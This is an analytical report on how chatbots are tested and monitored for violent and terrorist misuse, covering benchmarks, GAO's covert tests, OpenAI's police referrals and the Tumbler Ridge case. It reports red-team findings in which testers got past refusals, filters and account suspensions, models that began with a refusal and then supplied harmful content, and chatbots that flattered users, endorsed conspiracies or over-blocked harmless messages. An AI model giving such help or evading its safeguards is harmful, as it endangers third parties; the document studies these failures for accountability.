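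Even percentages this small affect many people. Suppose a provider handles 50 million conversations a day, and one in a million comes from someone planning an attack that the filter covers. A filter that catches 95 percent of those 50 conversations stops about 47. If it also blocks 0.38 percent of harmless conversations, that is 190,000 a day, or about 4,000 for every dangerous one it stops. At 0.05 percent, it is 25,000, or about 530 for every dangerous one. A block on its own is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

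A low success rate per attempt also protects less than it seems to, because a blocked user can try again. If each attempt has a 4.4 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 of them has a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a complicated plan would need several answers. If it needs five, and the person makes up to 20 attempts at each, the chance of getting all five is about 7 percent, and most people who try this will leave dozens of blocked requests for the provider to notice. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person who finds one way through may be able to use it again, which is why Anthropic's testers looked for a method that worked on every question.

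Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects over-refusal but not missed harm. Users leave a chatbot that refuses too much for one that doesn't, but the person harmed by an answer is rarely a customer who then leaves. Meta's experience partly supports this, since users rarely rewarded refusals with hearts. But companies also face other pressures. OpenAI announced its October restrictions even though they will make ChatGPT less useful to some people.

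### Why the strongest filters cover biology and chemistry

Anthropic built its classifiers mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Steel and colleagues write that the big developers' voluntary frameworks for severe risks also deal with catastrophic capabilities, such as biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, rather than everyday harms. Governments' reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

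One reason is that a single successful biological attack could kill far more people than a knife or vehicle attack, so a company may accept considerable drawbacks to guard against a small chance of one. Lack of knowledge is also a bigger obstacle to a biological attack, so a chatbot could help an attacker more. Almost all the controlled trials of uplift have been in biology or chemistry, so developers have better evidence of danger there.

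Dangerous questions about biology are easier to separate from ordinary conversation than questions about ordinary violence. Few people ask how to grow a dangerous virus, and a provider can vet many of the scientists who need to. Questions about knives, crowds, vehicles and famous attacks come from cooks, event organisers, novelists, students and people who have just watched the news, and often only the person's intentions separate a harmless request from a malicious one. GAO has noted that generative AI can't easily distinguish the two.

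If 5 percent of the 50 million daily conversations touched on violence and a filter wrongly blocked one in ten of those, it would stop 250,000 harmless conversations a day, ten times the number in the 0.05 percent example.

Providers therefore leave most requests about ordinary violence to the model's refusal training. Steel and colleagues held 60 test conversations on Claude's public website, on subjects that included terrorism but not biological weapons. In their main count, Anthropic's classifier visibly blocked none of these conversations, and nearly all the protection came from the model's own refusals.

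This division is easier to defend for knife and vehicle attacks, where a chatbot can add little, than for explosives. Making or repairing a bomb takes knowledge, requests for help with it are fairly recognisable, and both Boko Haram and the Las Vegas soldier asked about explosives. If companies want to extend their strongest filters to conventional attacks, explosives are the most sensible place to start.

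### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

The organisation behind the incident tracker published its first test of AI models on 1 July 2026. It built a list of 151 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the testers graded nearly 2,500 responses.

The models fully refused in 57 percent of cases. About a third of all responses gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could easily find with a web search. By another measure, 15 percent of responses began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a grader who looked only at the opening would have counted 72 percent as refusals. Refusal training could produce such responses if it mainly shapes an answer's first words, as some research suggests.

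The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. Models complied with 17 to 42 percent of requests depending on the wording around them, even though the technical content was the same.

The choice of models probably explains much of the low figure for improvised chemical weapons, which is surprising given companies' focus on chemical risks. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed. Anthropic's filters protect its own services, but not open-weight models that others publish.

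For the same reason, "about a third" is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini. The 27 models included two whose safety training third parties had removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving those two out would raise the rate of full refusals from 57 to about 61 percent. The models also differed a lot. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom.

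Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because real users can ask follow-up questions. That is fair for the models themselves, which are what the benchmark tested, but the companies behind some of them may add filters before the public can use them.

#### The October run

By October the organisation had extended its test to more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) defines failure as giving "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scoring below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's safety benchmarks. In some prompts, the user said outright that they were a terrorist.

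This standard is very strict. If 300 of the requests concern mass-casualty subjects, a model that gives a complete answer to one in 500 such requests on average will fail the test 45 percent of the time. At a rate of one in 100, it will fail about 95 percent of the time. The strictness is reasonable, since a single complete answer could be enough for an attacker. But a model that gives one complete answer fails just like a model that answers everything, so the headline result doesn't show how hard it was to get help.

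It also doesn't describe the chatbots that most people use. Only a handful of companies run frontier chatbots, so most of the 130 models must be something else. The October figure can't show whether models have become safer or more dangerous since July, because the number of models, the requests and the measure all changed.

### Longer conversations

Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Canada tested finished chatbots as well as the models behind them. In May and June 2026, they had an open-source AI model play a determined user who tried, in conversations of up to 20 turns, to obtain ten kinds of harmful output in English and French, covering terrorism, incitement to violence, hatred, self-harm, cyberbullying and intimate images made without consent. Another AI model graded each answer on whether the chatbot refused and how convincing and specific the answer was, and people reviewed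 the graded transcripts.

The simulated user got the harmful content in full in 145 of 420 conversations, or 35 percent. The rate varied widely between products.

| Product | Success through the programming interface | Success on the public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

These rates cover all six kinds of harm, not just terrorism. Claude's four failures on its website, for example, all involved finding tools for making intimate images, and it refused all the terrorism requests.

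ChatGPT's website looks safer than its programming interface, but the two served different models. The website sent most conversations to a smaller model and some to a stronger one. Steel and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the extra safety came from the website's filters or from the models.

Meta AI's classifier blocked 87 percent of the test conversations, which kept the success rate down to 5 percent, but it blocked harmless messages rather than harmful requests. It might well have blocked someone asking an innocent question about the same subject.

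The team deliberately measured missed harm rather than over-refusal, and every question in Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark was harmful. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on tests like these. A high ranking therefore shows that a chatbot is cautious, but not that it can tell dangerous users from curious ones.

#### When the same test gives a different result

The McGill team repeated each test up to three times, and in 27 percent of cases the chatbot failed in some repeats but not others. The figure was 50 percent for Gemini and 35 percent for ChatGPT. Some of the variation arose because the simulated user phrased things differently each time. Even so, one refusal is poor evidence that a chatbot will refuse the next person with the same aim.

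Google released a new version of the Gemini Flash model during the study, so the team ran the programming-interface tests on both. The overall share of attempts that got past the model's refusals rose from 58 to 62 percent, which could easily be chance. Gemini became better at refusing requests about self-harm, where successful attempts fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12. Successful attempts in English about terrorism rose from 4 of 9 to 8 of 9. With so few conversations, a gap that large would appear by chance about 13 percent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the new version was worse on terrorism, but it is a reason not to assume that every new version is safer.

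### Simulated teenagers and radicalising conversations

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots using accounts registered to 13-year-olds who appeared to be planning violence. The stated age was a reason for the chatbots to be especially careful, but eight of the ten regularly helped, and 76 percent of responses gave assistance, according to Steel and colleagues.

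The 76 percent figure is more than twice Tech Against Terrorism's "about a third", but the groups tested different chatbots with different questions and standards. Tech Against Terrorism counted only help that went beyond an easy web search. The gap therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more likely to help children. Many questions that a plotter asks early on, such as where a building is, look harmless on their own, so the share of responses that count as assistance depends heavily on how much of the conversation a grader considers.

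In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) examined whether chatbots reinforce extremist beliefs, not whether they help to plan attacks. Their July study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested ten systems, including companion apps, with conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The researchers coded about 1,800 responses.

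About one in 30 responses from mainstream systems was high-risk, and more than half challenged or redirected the user's harmful framing. Among these systems, companion apps were riskier than general chatbots. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. The difference suggests that the developer's choices matter more than the user's wording.

The mainstream systems also became less careful as conversations went on, with the average risk score rising from 1.6 to 2.1 on a scale from one to five. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken over time. Responses didn't become much more cautious when the prompts moved closer to real-world harm, and once a chatbot adopted a way of responding, it tended to keep to it. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down.

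The most common problem in the riskier responses was agreement with conspiracy theories. A filter for weapon instructions would not block such answers. Any danger comes from many individually mild replies, and refusing to talk might send the person to a chatbot like Arya. However, the study coded only what chatbots wrote and could not measure whether readers would have become more extreme.

### GAO's covert tests

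GAO tested the four most used chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies that the user was an investigator. It asked two of them, chosen at random, to help plan a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage.

All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Every time, the chatbots refused requests or removed information, or the provider suspended an account, but the investigators always got past these safeguards with well-known techniques.

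GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included a fire department's bomb squad commander. The checks also found mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

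Such mistakes might ruin an attack, or an attacker might correct them after one visit to the site. GAO's investigators found them by visiting, as a careful plotter would. "Viable" therefore means only that experts thought the plans could work. Nobody tried to carry one out, so the test can't show how often such plans would succeed.

The investigators ran the test once on each chatbot. One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but not to estimate how often it fails, and the McGill repeats show how much that can vary. GAO also withheld which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't compare the four companies.

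#### The companies' replies

Anthropic accepted that someone who tries hard enough can extract harmful answers from a chatbot and said it took the finding seriously, but said it couldn't verify GAO's results. Google said GAO had tested earlier versions of its models, which it continues to improve. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

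Google's point applies to almost every test in this field. GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, more than half a year after the tests. By then the companies had replaced several of the models, and nobody outside them can tell from GAO's results how the current ones would do. But the two versions of Gemini suggest that a newer model isn't automatically safer. A company that says its safeguards have improved could settle the question by letting GAO repeat the test and publish the result.

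### Testers and real attackers

Testers have advantages that most attackers lack. They often know the subject, or can ask someone who does, so they can recognise a useful answer and correct a bad one. Many also know the published techniques for getting past safeguards. The novices in the biology trials often couldn't tell when to trust the model. GAO noted that the time needed to get results could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

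Testers also don't give up after a refusal. A refusal may persuade an ambivalent person to stop, or make a frightened one worry that someone is watching. These effects could be among the most important benefits of refusals, but tests with professional testers or simulated users can't measure them.

On the other hand, attackers have more time than testers. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours, but a plotter can spend months, and the members of Boko Haram who met refusals could ask their trainers for help. A test that asks a single question in English, as Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark did, probably understates what such people can get. Its results may be closer to what an impulsive teenager would get.

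Real attempts at misuse can also fail for reasons unrelated to safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News. The model may have refused the important requests, or the users may have lacked materials and skill. Unless Anthropic publishes the model's answers, outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards caused the failure.

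### Unregistered, free and paid use

None of these tests compared how the same chatbot responds to unregistered visitors, free account holders and subscribers.

| Test | What it tested | Main result | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July | 27 models, single questions | About a third of responses gave usable help | Not stated |
| October run, reported by CBS News | More than 130 models, hundreds of requests | Three in five failed | Not stated |
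| CCDH and CNN | Ten chatbots, users planning violence | 76% of responses gave assistance | Accounts registered to 13-year-olds |
| Steel and colleagues | Four products, long conversations | 35% of attempts succeeded | New accounts and programming interfaces |
| Dukić and colleagues | Ten systems, radicalising conversations | One in 30 mainstream responses was high-risk | Not stated |
| GAO | Four chatbots, one attack plan each | All four produced a plan | Account on at least one; free or paid not stated |

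The McGill website tests come closest to unregistered use because they used new accounts, which have no earlier conversations for the provider to consider. But a new user has still signed up, and may get a different model than an anonymous visitor would. GAO's report mentions suspended accounts, so its investigators must have been signed in to at least one service. The suspensions evidently didn't stop them from getting a plan.

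Safeguards could be stronger or weaker for unregistered visitors than for account holders. If the extra blocking that OpenAI promised for logged-out visitors in 2024 still exists and works, they would get less help with harmful requests. If they are given a smaller model, its answers might also be less useful, but its refusals might be easier to get around.

Researchers could find out quite cheaply by using software to put the same harmful requests to each chatbot many times without an account, with a free account and with a subscription. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 35 to 25 percent, they would need about 330 conversations for each kind of access, compared with the 60 that the McGill team held on each website. They would have to record which model answered, to avoid the problem that arose with ChatGPT's website. They should also include harmless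 questions on the same subjects to check whether the logged-out version looks safer only because it refuses more of everything.

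## How providers monitor use and when they call the police

A user whose request is refused or filtered can try again. By monitoring use, a provider can identify that user, close the account and, in the most serious cases, make a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority on the provider's own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At least two of its referrals that year led to arrests, but nobody has shown how much violence referrals prevent. In the best-known case, OpenAI banned a user, decided against a referral, and learned eight months later that the user had killed eight people.

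### From an automated flag to a referral

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that a former manager deserves to die. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems look for signs of danger in what people write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about a passage at more length, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. If one of them flags the remark, a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer may dismiss the flag if the user is writing a crime novel, or pass the case on if the user has also asked where the manager parks.

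When OpenAI bans someone, it closes the account, may ban the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, assessing the risk against set criteria and consulting mental health experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, but it does not report most bans, including most of those for violence.

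The later steps depend more on knowing who the user is.

| Step | What the provider needs | What remains without an account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The words or files; earlier chats help | The current conversation |
| Human review | The surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time | The current conversation, perhaps with others from the same browser |
| Warning, pause or ban | An account to restrict | Ending the session, requiring a login, or blocking a browser or network |
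| Search for linked accounts | Details that recur, such as an email address, phone number, payment card or device | Cookies and network addresses |
| Referral | Enough for the police to find the person | A network address, a time, a rough location and anything the person revealed |

Automated flagging suffers less than other kinds of monitoring when users have no account, but OpenAI is making its safeguards depend more on a user's history. ChatGPT can now use safety summaries, short notes about worrying things in earlier conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases where a user might harm someone else. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably misstate what the user said.

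Access without an account weakens referrals to the police the most. Police who receive only a network address and a time have to ask an internet company whose connection it was, and it may belong to a café or a service that hides its customers' locations. People can give false details when they open an account, but the account still gives investigators more to check.

Investigators can also start with a suspect and ask the provider for the account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Investigators looking into child abuse sites on the dark web wanted OpenAI to identify one ChatGPT user.

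Much less is public about when other providers call the police. Anthropic has disclosed some misuse, such as the failed missile projects in Yemen, and at least one of the four companies in GAO's covert test suspended an investigator's account. Neither example shows how serious a threat would have to be before Anthropic or Google would report it to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, a person reviewed it, and the company banned it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the company decided not to.

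In February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, writing that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" (O'Leary, 2026). A threat can be credible without being imminent, and this attack was still eight months away. OpenAI could therefore have judged the user's intentions correctly and still found that the account did not meet the threshold.

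The attacker also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed it, and the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when or why the attacker opened it, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban interrupted anything the attacker was doing.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI could identify a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

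The letter gives no date for the new criteria, but OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by February, OpenAI might have caught the account by rechecking its old bans against them. O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags, but did not promise to recheck old bans.

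It is uncertain whether a referral would have stopped the attack. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the attacker had apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. Local police had already been to the family's home after the attacker started a fire there while on drugs. The chats might have persuaded police to treat all these signs together as a serious threat, or might have led only to another visit.

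In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge in the account of its safety process it published a few days later. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits over the missed referral, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. The suits may help settle what a chatbot company must report, which AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) treats as an open legal question.

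### Two referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, said he had bought guns, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic monitor, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

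The analyst had named a target, a method and a deadline. He would probably have met even the older, stricter criteria, so the case doesn't show that the looser ones work better. His lawyer said he did not own any guns. He may have been describing a fantasy, or he may have lied to ChatGPT about the guns and still been dangerous. The guilty plea doesn't show whether he would have attacked her.

The other case, which Rijo (2026) describes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, is from Brazil. The authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in detention and was released on 13 August, on conditions that included staying away from his son.

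His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, the police would have to guess whether he and ChatGPT were making up a story, whether ChatGPT had encouraged him, or whether he had carried on after it urged him to get help.

Neither man appears to have had an extremist motive, but the same process could catch a lone extremist who confided in a chatbot as they did. It is less likely to catch a group like Boko Haram, whose questions about vehicle repair and logistics would look ordinary.

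### OpenAI's statement of 30 October 2026

OpenAI announced its referral figure in the same post as its new limits on answers about violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks or compare in detail how much harm they caused, but people can still ask how attacks affected victims and what the warning signs were. Stricter rules for teenagers cover practical information about weapons and security systems. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI did not define the warning signs that will make ChatGPT more cautious.

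The post states that OpenAI "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and that these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so OpenAI made about one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users.

The increase is still large. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At the latest rate OpenAI would make about 800 a year, at least 27 times as many. The looser criteria probably explain much of the rise, but ChatGPT also has more users than before, and the two figures may not count the same kinds of case.

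As Rijo notes, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter. The most important omission for judging the risk from extremists is the number of referrals that involved terrorism.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals help. The first was about the Brazilian farmer. If he spent 54 days in detention before 13 August, police were holding him by 20 June, so OpenAI made that referral before the third quarter began. The second was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which may be the financial analyst's.

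OpenAI does publish exact counts of other sensitive reports. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. OpenAI could publish a similar count of violence referrals by country, type of threat and outcome without identifying anyone.

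OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company said it would include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it didn't commit to publishing outcomes or the number of accounts it bans.

### False alarms among 500 million users

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning violence. A classifier flags 90 percent of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

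flags on dangerous users = 500 × 0.9 = 450

flags on harmless users = 499,999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 500,000

Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is dangerous. The classifier is right about 99.9 percent of harmless people, but there are a million of them for every dangerous person. If the provider reported every flag, the police would receive half a million reports about people who had planned nothing.

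The provider could have staff read the flags instead. If the flags arrive over a month and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 41,700 hours, or a month's work for about 300 full-time reviewers. A team of 30 would read a tenth of the flags and, if it read them in random order, would see only about 45 of the 450 dangerous users.

OpenAI has not published the size of the team that reviews chats. In 2025 it described "a small team" trained in its usage policies, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that is supposed to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

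A second automated review makes the job manageable. Suppose a slower, more capable AI model rereads each flagged conversation in full and keeps 95 percent of the dangerous users and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose human reviewers then refer 80 percent of the dangerous users they see and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Share who are dangerous |
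|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 | 1 in 1 million |
| After the classifier | 450 | 500,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second AI review | 428 | 10,000 | 1 in 24 |
| After human review | 342 | 100 | 3 in 4 |

Thirty reviewers could now spend 24 minutes on each conversation, and most of the people they refer would be dangerous. But each stage would also miss some dangerous users, for a total of 158 out of 500. Human reviewers would have seen more than half of those 158 and decided not to refer them, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

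These results depend on later reviews catching earlier mistakes, which may not happen. A realistic murder story could fool the classifier, the second model and the human reviewer for the same reason. If reviewers wrongly referred 10 percent of the remaining harmless users instead of 1 percent, the police would hear about 1,000 harmless people along with the 342 dangerous ones.

The provider also has to decide how sure its reviewers should be before they call the police. With a stricter rule, they might refer 40 percent of the dangerous users they see and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, or 171 dangerous people and 10 harmless ones. Under the looser rule, they would refer another 171 dangerous people and another 90 harmless ones.

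That trade-off is less favorable than it looks, because many people who plan violence never carry it out. If one in ten would have attacked, the looser rule finds 17 future attackers for every 90 harmless people it adds. It also adds 154 people who had made plans but would have dropped them. OpenAI moved its criteria toward the looser rule. That may well have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company can check without its real figures.

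### Privacy, mistaken police visits and people who stop talking

Every human review intrudes on someone's privacy, and most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. In the example, reviewers read the private conversations of 10,000 harmless users to find 428 dangerous ones. Staff and contractors also read chats for other reasons. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), leaked internal documents show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some full of sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models.

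The Wall Street Journal described a meeting at which some OpenAI employees pushed for more referrals to the police, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. In a statement about a legal dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said that it intended to offer encryption that would keep conversations inaccessible even to the company. Reviewers couldn't read those conversations unless the system could release the most serious cases to them.

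A mistaken referral to the police can do much more harm than a mistaken ban. Futurism asked how OpenAI would handle "swatters", who could impersonate someone and type threats into ChatGPT to get armed police sent to that person's home. Readers also warned that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Requiring an account does little on its own to prevent swatting, since an impersonator can open one in the victim's name. Police can reduce the danger by checking a report before they act, though they have less time to check if the provider tells them an attack is imminent.

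OpenAI has treated suicide differently from threats to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that in 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. The difference makes sense, because a threat to someone else endangers a person who has no say in the conversation. But the two often overlap. The Florida analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill himself after killing his former girlfriend, and the soldier in Las Vegas shot himself.

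The hardest harm to measure is that reporting users to the police may deter people who want help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot because telling a doctor or a relative feels impossible. A good answer could calm them or point them to a crisis line. If they expect the provider to report the conversation to the police, they may not start it. Some people planning attacks will stay away for the same reason, which deprives them of any help the chatbot would have given but also means the provider can't notice them.

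A milder option is to tell someone other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has told parents with a linked account if it closes their teenager's account over violence. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests in which other alerts failed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. These failures did not concern violence, but they give parents who rely on violence alerts reason to worry.

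The worst cases justify a call to the police despite these drawbacks. One example is a specific threat to kill a named person this month, even if the person making it turns out not to own a gun. The case for a referral is much weaker when the only evidence is violent fantasies written over a few days, because most people who write them will never hurt anyone.

### Whether monitoring prevents violence

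OpenAI's evidence that referrals disrupt plots consists of individual cases in which police arrested someone before any attack took place. The absence of an attack doesn't establish that the arrest prevented one, because the person might never have acted anyway.

Chat records have been more clearly useful after a crime, when they can help convict someone but can no longer protect the victims. Prosecutors in Tampa quoted a double-murder suspect's ChatGPT conversations in charging documents, according to Particle News, and OpenAI gave data to police in the case of a shooting at Florida State University.

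OpenAI and the police could test whether referrals prevent violence by comparing people just above the referral threshold with people just below it. The two groups should be about equally dangerous, so if fewer people above the threshold went on to commit violence, the referrals probably helped. They could also use the recent change in criteria to compare people OpenAI reports now with similar people it did not report a year earlier.

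Even with full access to the records, researchers would need time to find out whether referrals prevent attacks. Suppose 2 percent of the people just below the threshold later attack someone and a referral cuts this to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group, or nearly three years of referrals at the latest rate. They could get a quicker but weaker answer by checking how often police who followed up a referral found a weapon or other signs of preparation.

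A ban is easier to get around than an arrest, and its effect on violence is even less clear. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account. Some users also work with several companies' models, as OpenAI found when it investigated scams and influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably from Russia, that came back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but not what the operation did with them.

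### What misuse teaches providers

Iterative deployment is easier to justify for finding misuse than for finding ordinary faults. A small group of staff can discover that a model ignores instructions, but can only guess how a scammer or terrorist would use it. Testing with vetted users doesn't solve this, because vetting is meant to keep such people out.

After two years of reporting on the misuse it finds through monitoring, OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of their work. This finding is useful to other providers and to the police, and nobody could have established it in a laboratory.

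A provider mostly finds the misuse it is looking for. In 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, according to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They therefore missed how many people were having disturbing conversations with a chatbot that flattered them and, in some cases, offered to help them plan a suicide. OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users, and having more would not have led its investigators to look for these conversations.

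Companies can also ignore people who report harmful answers. Campaigners reported 20 to OpenAI and got one reply, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The company may have used the other 19 reports without answering, but the people who sent them had no way to know.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, objects to the whole approach. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he called it trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. If an update makes a chatbot flatter users, the company can restore the old version within days, but it can't undo the harm to the victims of an attack it missed.

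Counting these lessons as a benefit of open access is also somewhat circular, since a provider that never opened its chatbot to the public would have had much less misuse to learn about. The argument is strongest if dangerous people would otherwise use a rival service or an open-weight model that nobody monitors. In that case, the provider of a monitored chatbot could alert the police to someone they would have missed.

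A provider can learn from unregistered visitors how people phrase dangerous requests and which safeguards fail, but it learns much less about how a plot develops over weeks or whether someone comes back after a refusal.

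## What a sign-up step changes

Requiring a free account would stop few determined plotters, because anyone can open one in minutes. The requirement is mainly useful because it creates a record. Stronger identity checks give better evidence of who someone is, but they shut out more innocent people and may push some plotters towards models that nobody monitors.

### From an email address to an identity document

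Requiring an email address is the weakest check. It deters people acting on impulse, but also people who value their privacy or don't want the bother. Anyone else can create a new address for free, so closing an account achieves little by itself. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, developers who copy a rival's model by harvesting its answers often use "thousands of fake accounts". A lone attacker has fewer resources but needs only one account. An email address does at least give police something to trace.

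A phone number is harder to replace. In April 2024 OpenAI used one to verify each new account, according to gHacks' *ChatGPT no longer requires an account to use*. Phone companies can often tell the police who pays for a number. But requiring a number excludes people who share a phone, and someone hiding from a violent partner may not want to give one out.

Requiring a payment card links the account to a bank, which has usually checked its customer's identity. The requirement keeps out many children, people without a card and people who can't spare $8 a month, but not plotters who have money or backers, as Boko Haram did. A paywall may therefore select for the most committed users, who then get a stronger model.

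Age estimates are meant to protect children, and they reveal little about who someone is. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude and asks them to confirm their age when they set up an account. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, if the company later detects signs that a user is a minor, it disables the account until the user proves their age through an outside company. This check could affect some violent plots, since the attacker in Pirkkala was 16. It won't deter adults, although it may lock some out by mistake. A person who opens a new account also leaves behind much of the history used to estimate their age.

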